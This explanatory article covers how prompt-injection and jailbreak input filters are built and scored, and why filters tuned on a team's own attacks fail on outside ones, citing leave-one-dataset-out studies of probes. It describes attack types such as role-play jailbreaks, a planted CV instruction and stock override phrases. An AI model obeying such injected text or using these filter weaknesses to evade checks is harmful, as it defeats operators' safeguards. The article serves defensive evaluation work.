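# Input filters fitted to their own team's attacks, and what automated red-teaming tools add

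## What is an input filter, and how do teams usually test one?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one fragment, or token, at a time. Companies use these models to build applications such as customer-service chatbots, email summarisers, and tools that search a company's files and report what they find. Some people try to make the models do things the operator did not intend, either by typing text into the application or by planting it in documents the model will later process. An input filter, a common defence, checks a message or document before it reaches the model and either blocks it or passes it on. Researchers and vendors also call input filters detectors, classifiers or guardrails, though a guardrail may check the model's output as well.

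The natural way to test an input filter is to attack it. How much a team learns from the test depends a good deal on who wrote the attacks.

### Where the filter sits

In the simplest arrangement, an application joins the user's message to the developer's own instructions (the system prompt) and sends both to the model. An input filter checks text before it reaches the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for such filters, describes the usual design, in which the filter takes in a single piece of text and returns a decision or a score. It keeps no record of earlier requests and doesn't receive the model's reply. If the filter blocks the text, the user typically gets a stock refusal. Otherwise, the text goes through unchanged.

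*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), an account of the open-source filter prompt-shield, lists inputs besides the chat box that an attacker might control: a document in a collection that the application searches, an email that it will summarise, or the response of an outside tool. Vendors therefore place checks at more than one point. Microsoft, for instance, scans user input for attacks by the user, and scans both user input and tool responses for instructions hidden in documents.

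An attack that gets past the filter can still fail, because the model may refuse it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and comparison of filters, counts a jailbreak as successful only when the filter lets it through and the model then produces harmful content. Results for the filter alone therefore measure something different from results for the whole application, and the two are easy to confuse.

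### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a user's attempt to get around the restrictions on what a model will output. For example, a user might ask a model to play a story character who has no rules, then ask the character for something the model normally refuses to provide.

In a direct prompt injection, the user gives the model instructions that compete with the developer's. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, gives an example in which the developer instructs the model to translate whatever follows into French, and the user asks it to rewrite the text in an eighteenth-century style instead. The request is harmless, but the user has taken over a decision that belonged to the developer.

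In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes something that the application will later read, and needs no access to the application itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the hypothetical example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. The user is the victim here, which NIST describes as a frequent outcome of such attacks.

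The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" overlap in practice. Willison (2024) complained that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and Shire and Kim's collection of injection attacks includes role-play, which NIST lists as a jailbreak technique. A score for "prompt injection" therefore covers whatever attacks the compiler put under that name.

All these attacks are hard to screen out because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with no strict separation between them. David C contrasts them with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A filter for a language model has to infer from the text whether it contains an instruction that doesn't belong there, and harmless text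 can look much the same. *SingGuard-NSFA*, a 2026 paper on filters for AI agents, pairs attacks with similar but harmless text, such as a demand that the model discard its earlier instructions and a user's polite "Please ignore my previous question."

### The main kinds of filter

The oldest kind of filter uses hand-written patterns, which can be keywords, phrases or regular expressions (formulas that match strings of characters). Shire and Kim built one as a baseline. It blocks a message if it finds even one phrase that overrides instructions, attempt to extract the system prompt, cue for role-play or sign of encoded text. Such a filter is fast, and anyone can see why it blocked a message, but it misses wording that nobody wrote a pattern for. David C advises being wary of any defence that blocks known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase endlessly.

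A second design stores past attacks and blocks any new text that is too similar to one of them. To measure similarity, software converts each text into a list of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. This gives some protection against reworded attacks, but Munirathinam points out that it gives no protection against an attack whose meaning is unlike everything in the store.

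In a trained classifier, a learning algorithm chooses the warning signs. Developers collect thousands of labelled examples, both attacks and harmless texts, and the algorithm adjusts a model until its scores separate the two. The model can be as simple as a weighted count of words and word pairs, but it is more often a small neural network, such as Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Wang and colleagues say classifiers generalise to new attacks better than rules do but need a lot of training data. Munirathinam adds that they tend to block legitimate questions *about* attacks.

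A team can also use a second language model as a judge, giving it written instructions and the incoming text and asking whether the text is an attack. In one such system, SelfDefend, the judge summarises the request's purpose before giving its verdict. Judges handle a wide range of attacks and can explain their decisions, but they need far more computing power than a small classifier. NIST also warns that a detector built on a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

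The last kind, a probe, is a small classifier that works on the model's activations rather than the text. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the input, and the probe checks whether they resemble those that attacks produce. Because the model has already begun processing the input by then, Wang and colleagues put such methods in a separate class, between checks on the input and checks on the output. A probe can still stop a request before the model replies. It requires access to the model's internals, so a team that rents a closed model over the internet cannot use one.

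Real products mix these designs. Munirathinam reviewed the widely used open-source tools and found that each combined pattern matching, a trained classifier and a similarity check against stored attacks in some proportion.

### How to score a filter

A filter can miss an attack, or it can block a harmless message. Suppose that a tester sends it 1,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks, with these (invented) results:

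| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The catch rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Shire and Kim stress that a block by an input filter is final because the message never reaches the model, so in this example 45 people with ordinary requests are refused.

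Researchers often compress such a table into one number, the F1 score. It combines the catch rate with precision, the share of blocked messages that really were attacks. The filter blocked 125 messages and 80 of them were attacks, so precision is 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

F1 ranges from 0, for a filter that catches nothing, to 1, for a perfect filter. But it depends on the proportion of attacks among the messages. If the same 100 attacks were mixed with 9,900 harmless messages instead of 900, the filter would block 495 of the harmless ones. Precision would drop to about 14% and F1 to 0.24, although the catch rate and the false-positive rate would stay the same. Attacks make up 53% of Shire and Kim's test set, so the same filter would have a much lower F1 in an application where attacks are rare.

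Most filters other than plain patterns give each message a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the filter blocks. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless messages score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches both attacks but also blocks one harmless message. Raising it to 0.8 lets all the harmless messages through, but also the attack that scored 0.6.

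AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The five messages form six pairs of one attack and one harmless message. The attack scores higher in five of them, so AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. AUC is useful for comparing filters whose makers set their thresholds differently. But a deployed filter runs at one threshold, and Shire and Kim caution that AUC does not show how it performs there.

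### The ordinary way of testing

In a typical small team, two or three developers write, say, 50 attacks. Some tell the model to ignore its instructions, some use role-play, a few contain encoded text, and a few are hidden in a sample document. The developers run the suite, and the filter catches 34. They read the 16 that got through and repair the filter, perhaps by adding patterns or stored examples, lowering the threshold, or rewording an instruction to the judge. On the next run, the filter catches 45. After another round or two it catches all 50, and the team records a catch rate of 100%.

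Each release must then pass the finished suite. Smetanskyi (2026), in *OWASP LLM Security Testing Checklist (2026)*, recommends running curated sets of attack prompts before a release and at intervals afterwards, and lists direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks as tests an application must pass. This is one practitioner's checklist, not a survey of what teams do, but the practice will be familiar to software developers.

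A developer can write fifty attacks in an afternoon and run them quickly after every change to the filter. Each repair fixes a real weakness. The suite is most useful for catching regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. If a colleague tidies up the patterns, or a vendor updates the model that serves as judge, an attack that the filter caught last month may get through today. A developer who runs the suite will see this within minutes.

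The problem is reading the 100% as a forecast. People who build statistical models distinguish a development set from a test set. Developers use the examples in a development set to write rules, train a classifier or choose a threshold. A test set contains examples that have influenced none of those decisions, so a score on it can estimate how the filter will do on new examples of the same sort. Once a developer repairs the filter in response to a missed test attack, that attack belongs to the development set.

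Shire and Kim divided 35,000 texts into 27,093 for training, 3,989 for validation (a development set for choosing settings such as the threshold) and 3,918 for testing. For each trained classifier, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002, chose the one with the best F1 on the validation texts, and didn't change it afterward. They kept all paraphrases of a text in the same part as the original, because a reworded copy of a training example would be easy to classify. They also finished their hand-written patterns before the evaluation began. The team with fifty attacks, however, kept changing its filter until the score was perfect, so its suite is a development set and the team has no test set.

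A perfect score on fifty attacks that a few colleagues wrote, and then tuned the filter against, doesn't show how many of other people's attacks the filter would catch. The score would be strong evidence if the fifty were a random sample of the attacks the filter will face in use and nobody had adjusted the filter to them, because a filter that missed 6% of attacks would catch fifty in a row less than one time in twenty. NIST holds that a defence should also be judged against attacks its designers did not foresee. The two results can differ widely. One of Munirathinam's own detectors had an F1 of 1.000 on a synthetic set published with it and 0.000 on fifty documents that had played no part in its design. Tools such as garak and promptfoo can supply a team with attacks it did not write.

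## How does a filter become fitted to its own team's attacks?

A filter's score on the suite it was tuned against overstates how well it will do on other people's attacks. An invented example shows why.

### An example with forty attacks

Suppose a team writes 40 attacks in 8 families of five. The attacks in a family share one idea and differ only in wording or detail. One family might consist of messages that claim to come from an administrator, another of requests in encoded text, and another of instructions planted in a document. On the first run, the filter catches 26 of the 40. The team keeps repairing the filter and rerunning the attacks until it catches all 40.

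Someone outside the team then supplies 400 held-out attacks, meaning attacks that played no part in writing, training or adjusting the filter. The attacks come from 20 families, with 20 in each. The team's suite covers 8 of these families.

| | Attacks | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's own suite, after tuning | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Outside attacks, 8 known families | 160 | 152 | 95% |
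| Outside attacks, 12 new families | 240 | 96 | 40% |
| All outside attacks | 400 | 248 | 62% |

The generalisation gap is the catch rate on the suite used for tuning minus the catch rate on held-out attacks, here 100 − 62 = 38 percentage points. The harm is that the team believes almost nothing gets through, when 38% of the outside attacks do. The gap doesn't mean that the repairs made the filter worse. The filter may well have caught fewer than 62% of the outside attacks before the team started, but nobody ran that test.

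### What happens in the tuning loop

One of the 14 attacks that got through on the first run might be a message that claims to come from an administrator. A developer who reads it might add a pattern that matches the exact words of that claim. Or the developer might tell a judge model to treat any unverified claim of authority as suspicious, which could cover the whole family of attacks and some related families.

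A repair that covers a whole family of attacks and one that covers a single sentence may both add just one caught attack on the next run. The score distinguishes them only if the family contains other missed attacks, and with five attacks to a family there won't be many. The narrow repair is often quicker to write and will hardly ever block a harmless message, so a developer who worries about false positives has a good reason to choose it. After fourteen narrow repairs, the filter has a perfect score but handles other people's attacks much as it did before.

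Narrow repairs are a weakness in the filter, and scoring the filter on the attacks that prompted those repairs is a separate mistake in measurement. A team could make narrow repairs and still find out how little they achieved by running forty different attacks. It could also make only broad repairs, score them on the old suite, and record 100% for a filter whose true catch rate is 97%. Attacks from elsewhere also become less useful as a test once a team has tuned on them. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a review by a company that sells protection for AI systems, warns that public attack datasets go stale because defenders train on them, which inflates catch rates.

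A filter also misses kinds of attack that the suite doesn't contain, because the people who wrote its rules also wrote the attacks, drawing on the same reading and the same idea of what an attacker wants. If nobody on the team has thought of spreading a request across several languages, the filter has no rule for it and the suite has no test for it, so the score stays at 100%. Asking the same people for more attacks is of limited help, since most of what they write will belong to families they already know. Published collections can be just as narrow. HiddenLayer advises against using two datasets of 82 and 83 texts, each apparently written by one person taking part in a hacking contest.

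A suite can also have a recognisable style, and a filter may learn the style instead of the attack. HackAPrompt, a collection of about 600,000 prompts, contains many that try to make a model say it has been "PWNED" in one fixed phrase. Harmless messages hardly ever mention that phrase, so a filter could do well on this data by looking for it. HiddenLayer says that a team that concentrates on this collection will end up with a "PWNED detector". In a home-made suite, the giveaway is more often a stock phrase that its writers habitually use to tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions. If 30 of the 40 attacks contain some version of that phrase, a filter that blocks it catches those 30 but misses the same attack in other words. Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that trained classifiers pick up such signs across a range of attack datasets, without any developer choosing them.

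### Splitting the gap in two

The outside results make it possible to separate some of these causes. Let S be the catch rate on the tuned suite, K the catch rate on outside attacks from known families, N the catch rate on outside attacks from new families, and w the share of outside attacks that belong to new families. The catch rate on the whole outside set is (1 − w)K + wN, so

gap = S − [(1 − w)K + wN] = (S − K) + w(K − N)

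S − K is the loss on familiar kinds of attack when the filter is given examples it wasn't tuned on. In the example, this is 100 − 95 = 5 points. The remainder, w(K − N), is the further loss from outsiders using kinds of attack the team never considered. With w = 0.6, this is 0.6 × (95 − 40) = 33 points.

The 5 points come from narrow repairs and from scoring the filter on the attacks that prompted those repairs, while the 33 points come from the team's blind spots. Reliance on surface features can add to both figures, because outsiders write even familiar attacks in their own style. The 5 points may therefore overstate the effect of tuning on particular items. The team could check this by writing new attacks in its eight families and seeing whether the filter catches more of them than of the outsiders' attacks in the same families.

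The team has to judge where one family ends and another begins, and that judgement affects the split. If the team counted all attacks that pretend to have authority as one family, some of the "new" families would become "known". K would probably fall, and points would move from the 33 to the 5, though the total would still be 38.

The total depends on the outside set as well as on the filter. This filter's gap would be 5 points on a set containing only known families and 60 points on a set containing only new ones, so a published gap is hard to interpret without knowing where the held-out attacks came from. The 62% also doesn't predict how the filter will do in use, since real attackers may keep to a few popular families or avoid them altogether.

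### What a perfect score would prove

If the 40 attacks were a fresh random sample, drawn independently of one another, a filter with a true miss rate of p would catch all of them with probability (1 − p)^40. That probability drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.07

The team could say with 95% confidence that its filter misses at most about 7% of attacks.

But five attacks built on one idea are not five independent observations, because a filter that catches one of them will probably catch the others. If the filter always catches either a whole family or none of it, the suite contains only 8 independent observations, and the bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. Most suites will lie somewhere between this extreme and full independence. The closer a suite is to this extreme, the less extra variants help. Ten more attacks in every family would lower the 7% bound, which assumes independence,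 to 2.5%, but would leave the 31% bound unchanged.

Neither bound holds after tuning. Both calculations rely on a poor filter being unlikely to get a perfect score on attacks it was not tuned on. A team that keeps repairing its filter until it catches 40 out of 40 will reach that score whether the filter misses 5% of other people's attacks or 60%, so the score is no evidence against a high miss rate. In the example, the filter misses 38% of the outside attacks, which is above both bounds. The 31% bound also depends on the eight families being a random sample of those attackers use, but they are just the ones the developers thought of. The first-run score of 26 out of 40 was not influenced by any repairs, but it describes a filter that the team has since replaced.

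### The theory of reusing a test set

Tuning a filter against a test suite is an example of what statisticians call adaptive data analysis, in which an analyst chooses the next test based on earlier results from the same data. The theory assumes that the test items are a random sample from the population of interest, which a home-made suite is not, so it covers only the harm from reusing the data.

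If a team fixes m filters in advance and scores them all on the same n randomly drawn attacks, a standard bound applies. With probability 1 − δ, every score is within

√( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

of the filter's true catch rate. Because m appears inside a logarithm, extra filters cost little. For a margin of ten points at 95% confidence, one filter needs about 180 attacks, ten filters need about 300, and a thousand need about 530.

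The bound fails when the design of each filter depends on the scores of earlier ones. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) showed that an analyst who reads averages directly off the sample may, in the worst case, need a sample that grows in proportion to m. That is no better than collecting a fresh test set for every version of the filter, which textbooks recommend but few people can do.

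The same group demonstrated the effect on random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new records. They used half the records for training and half as the test set. The analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the training half, kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the test half, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the test half. All 500 correlations were due to chance, and the check against the test half had selected those that also appeared there by chance. A developer who tries several patterns and keeps those that catch something in the suite is selecting in much the same way.

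Their remedy is to limit what the analyst learns about the test set. Software keeps the set hidden and compares each score on it with the score on the training data. If the two agree, it reports only that. Otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a related scheme for machine-learning competitions, which publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the best one so far.

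This problem has occurred in real competitions. The company Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data, then bases the final ranking on another part. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on Higgs boson data with close to 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its visible score. It ranked first on that score but finished eighth on the hidden data.

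### Why reuse often does less harm than the theory allows

The test sets that researchers have shared for a decade would be nearly worthless if reuse were always so damaging. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used heavily to compare image classifiers. They built new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

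They considered three possible causes of the drop: tuning to the old test images (the adaptivity gap), a difference between the kinds of image in the old and new sets (the distribution gap), and chance in sampling the new images. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point either way, so it can't explain a drop of 11. To separate the other two, they compared models of different ages. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost more if tuning caused the drop, but they lost less. On CIFAR-10, a method from before the era of neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best recent model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one.

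Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. Crowd workers had helped to choose them, and accuracy depended heavily on the rule for turning the workers' votes into a test set. Average ImageNet accuracy fell by 12 points under one rule and rose by 2 under another, which took the images that workers agreed on most, although all the images came from the same pool and had correct labels. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) criticised the way the team had matched new images to old ones, on the grounds that nobody can measure workers' agreement about an image exactly. If that criticism is right, part of the drop comes from the matching, not from reuse. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that if reuse lowered every model's accuracy by the same number of points, comparing models of different ages would not reveal it.

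Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured this more directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026). They trained 36,000 models on image, signal and text tasks. Each time, they tried 30 combinations of general settings, such as how fast the model learns, and picked the best using either the test set or separate validation data. Picking on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by at most 1.6 points on a small signal task and a paraphrase task. On CIFAR-10, both methods chose the same settings nearly half the time. As a check, they also trained models on the test items, which raised accuracy on those items to 98.9–100%.

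Tuning a filter by hand lies somewhere between these two experiments. Choosing a learning rate offers little opportunity to memorise particular test items, because it affects every answer a model gives. A pattern written for one missed attack affects little besides that attack, so a filter made of such patterns has in effect been trained on its test. Fregonara and colleagues caution that manual tuning, where each attempt builds on the last, could inflate scores more than their random search did.

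Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, offer a way to judge how narrow a set of repairs is. They had AI agents develop models with repeated feedback from a validation set, then compressed each agent's strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A fresh agent given only the prompt and the training data largely matched the original performance. A strategy that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of thousands of test items. They then gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data, and this gap disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short prompt.

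A filter with one rule for each missed attack does poorly by this standard, because any description of it grows with the suite. The bound given earlier also weakens quickly if m counts the different filters that the feedback could have led to. Suppose the developers learned only which of the 40 attacks got through, and made a single round of repairs. There are 2^40 possible lists of passes and failures, so m = 2^40, and with n = 40 the bound guarantees only that the score is within 63 points of the truth. In practice the developers read the full text of each attack, which tells them far more.

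Work on richer feedback gives another reason to doubt that the reassuring results from image classification apply to filters. Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers avoid the worst overfitting because they mostly respond to clear improvements on the previous record, which reveal little about the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports results on several tasks, because there are then many ways to be best. When they deliberately exploited the feedback from four language-model benchmarks, the 90th-percentile gap between reused and held-out scores averaged 8.4 points with feedback by task and 4.1 points with feedback on the overall score alone. The exploits needed thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But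 a filter team gets richer feedback than in either case, since it can study every item its filter got wrong.

The size of the test set also matters. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images, while the invented suite has 40 attacks. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that even the Ladder can let entrants overfit severely when the sample is small.

### Which cause costs the most

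Tuning probably inflates the scores of hand-repaired filters more than it inflates scores in image classification, but that doesn't make it the main reason filters miss outsiders' attacks. The 5 and 33 points in the example are invented, but Fomin found a similar split in real data. He trained probes on a collection of attack and harmless datasets. AUC was 0.996 on unseen texts from datasets also used in training, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Since a perfect AUC is 1, new texts from familiar sources lowered AUC by at most 0.004, and unfamiliar sources lowered it by a further 0.084. Nobody repaired these probes by hand, and a dataset is not the same thing as an attack family, so the proportions won't carry over exactly to a small team's filter. The order of importance matches what Recht and colleagues found for images.

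There is also reason to expect unfamiliar material to matter more for filters than for image classifiers. Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce the original test sets, and the models still lost 11 or more points of accuracy on ImageNet. Real attacks need not resemble a team's suite, and attackers who are blocked by a filter have good reason to try something different.

This limits what a team can learn by setting aside half of its own attacks before it starts tuning. Testing on that half would correct the measurement for familiar attack families, lowering the 100% in the example to about 95%. The team would not see the other 33 points of the drop until someone else supplied the attacks.

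## How much worse do filters do on attacks from another source?

In published results, the drop ranges from almost nothing to a fall from catching nine in ten familiar attacks to catching only about one in three new ones. Both the filters and the way researchers built their tests contribute to this spread.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

People who train a filter usually pool several collections of attacks and harmless texts, and test the filter on a random part of the pool that they kept out of training. The training data then contains texts similar to each test text, written by the same people in the same format. In a study published in February 2026 and since revised, Fomin, of the AI security company Zenity, measured how much this inflates a filter's test scores.

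He assembled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them attacks. The attacks included plain requests for harmful material, jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails or tool responses, and attempts to make a model reveal a secret password. The harmless texts were mostly everyday questions and instructions, along with 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron. He merged one very small dataset into a similar one, which left 17 for the main test.

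Fomin's filter was the simplest kind of probe, built on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The probe takes the 4,096 activations from the model's last layer at the end of the user's message, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results. He kept the design plain because he wanted to compare ways of testing filters, not of building them.

The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The tester shuffles the whole pool, divides it into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has served as the test. In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, the parts are whole datasets. If f₋ᵢ is the filter trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is any measure of performance, then

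LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

With 17 datasets, the tester trains 17 filters and tests each on a source left out of its training. Researchers who study how models handle new kinds of data already used this procedure, and Fomin applied it to attack datasets. He points out that TaskTracker, an earlier probe, was trained without some *types* of attack, but its training and test texts came from the same datasets, so its test could not show whether the probe depended on the source.

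The probe's AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under LODO. A harmless text therefore outscored an attack about once in 250 comparisons under cross-validation and about once in 11 under LODO. The AUC was 0.997 on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets, because those test texts also come from sources the probe had trained on.

Probes on three other models also did worse under LODO. AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B, and from 0.998 to 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across all four models (one point is 0.01 AUC), although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points. All four probes were almost perfect under cross-validation, so those scores couldn't be used to predict that two of the probes would lose about twice as much as the others.

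Some of the gap may come from pooling. A dataset that contains only attacks has no AUC, so Fomin combined the scores of all 17 probes and calculated a single AUC. If one probe's scores run lower than another's, some of its attacks can score below the other's harmless texts, even though each probe ranks its own texts well. Such a shift would also hurt a deployed filter with a fixed threshold, but it differs from failing to recognise an attack.

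Other choices made the gap look smaller. Fomin picked the layer to probe on the other three models by its LODO result, which flatters the LODO figures slightly. The average also includes harmless datasets that the probe nearly always gets right under either test. On five datasets that mix attacks with harmless texts, the gap was 12.5 points. (He left out a sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of its texts are attacks. Including it would have raised the gap to 41.1.)

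### The loss differs from one dataset to the next

For each of the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared the probe's accuracy (the share of all texts it classified correctly) with and without training data from that source.

| Dataset | Contents | Source in training | Source left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, instruction overrides, harmless texts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
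| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless texts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Instruction overrides, harmless texts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | Manipulated context, harmless texts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The deepset test set has only 116 texts, which gives a margin of error of about seven points either way.

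Mosscap contains only attacks, so accuracy on it is the share of attacks caught. The probe missed one attack in 200 when it had trained on others from the same source, and one in five when it hadn't. An unfamiliar source can also cause false alarms. The Enron emails are all harmless, and the probe wrongly flagged 17% of them when it had trained on no others like them, compared with under 1% when it had.

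Catch rates on the other attack-only datasets, each left out of training in turn, ranged from 43% to 99%. The highest was on InjecAgent, a set of instructions planted in tool responses, but results there depended on the model the probe was used on. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of these attacks, and one on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B caught 29% or 65%, depending on the layer. A team can't assume that a filter will handle a new source just because a similar filter did.

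Fomin also left out whole categories of attack to measure how much training on the other datasets in the same category had helped. For indirect injection, accuracy was 62.3% when he left out one dataset at a time and 61.6% when he left out all three, so training on the other two added less than a percentage point. For jailbreaks, the figures were 70.8% and 69.8%. Accuracy fell much more for plain harmful requests, from 71.1% to 44.6%, which Fomin attributes to the close resemblance between the two datasets in that category.

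In Fomin's data, training the probe on other sources' examples from the same broad attack family gave it almost no help with a new source. A team that tunes its filter on some planted instructions may therefore not have covered indirect injection as a whole. Narrower families might carry over better, but he did not test them.

### Does the probe recognise attacks or datasets?

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts. A probe that recognizes a text as coming from one of these can label it correctly without detecting anything specific to attacks. The datasets are easy to tell apart. Every mosscap example, for instance, has the same system prompt about a secret password. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a text's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the original 18 datasets.

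That classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a very long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers like these features because many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as role-play or non-English text. Fomin could still identify the dataset 89.1% of the time from the raw activations his main probe used.

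To find out which features depended on a particular dataset, he trained another probe on the autoencoder's features and calculated how much of each feature's weight survived when he left a dataset out. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

A feature with retention near 1 matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. One feature lost 97% of its weight when Fomin removed the jayavibhav dataset, giving it a retention of 0.03. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, which was true of 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the share on Llama would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

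Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts barely distinguished attacks from harmless texts overall, as expected of features that mostly indicate which dataset a text came from. The other six were active much more often on attacks, so a developer running the usual checks would have taken them for good warning signs, but their usefulness depended on which datasets were in the pool.

Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. When he removed all 14, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. He gives more weight to another experiment, in which he found the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset and removed them before training the probe. The probe's LODO result got worse by 1.75 points on average, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. If the dataset directions had carried only irrelevant detail about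 the source, removing them should have improved transfer. Results varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21 points on a set of email attacks and a loss of 34 on InjecAgent.

So the information that identifies a dataset overlaps with the information that identifies an attack. InjecAgent, for example, is recognisable partly because its texts contain instructions planted in tool responses. A filter that discarded everything peculiar to a source would also discard some of the evidence of an attack.

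Removing those directions was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried. Adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second classifier can tell the datasets apart, improved performance by 0.4 points, but the results were unstable from run to run. Giving small datasets more weight lowered performance by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula, and balancing the categories of attack lowered it by 0.8. Balancing attacks against harmless texts had no real effect. Switching off the 22 shortcut features on Gemma helped most, with a gain of 0.7 points. Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, so a better-tuned version might gain more. All seven rework the same training data without adding attacks from a new source.

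### Ready-made filters on the same data

Fomin also ran filters built by other people. The table gives the share of texts each one flagged. The last row is his own probe, tested with LODO at a threshold of 0.5.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Password extraction | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
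| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's probe | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 6.8% |

These catch rates on other people's attacks don't measure a generalisation gap, because the table has no matching scores on data the makers used for tuning. Some of the filters may even have been trained on some of these datasets. A low figure also isn't always a failure. ProtectAI built its filter to detect prompt injection, so it is arguably correct to pass a plainly worded harmful request. The 8% on indirect injection is harder to excuse. The perfect scores on password extraction all come from one source and may be partly due to the system prompt that every example shares.

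A judge can be just as uneven. When Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, it caught 11% to 93% of indirect injections, depending on how he worded its instructions. The wording that caught the most also blocked far more harmless texts.

Wang and colleagues criticize filters for lacking "universality", because developers design them for one scenario or type of attack. Llama Guard's results fit that description. It catches nearly all plain harmful requests, which Meta trained it to catch, but fewer than a third of the jailbreaks.

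### Ten filters on 145 new prompts

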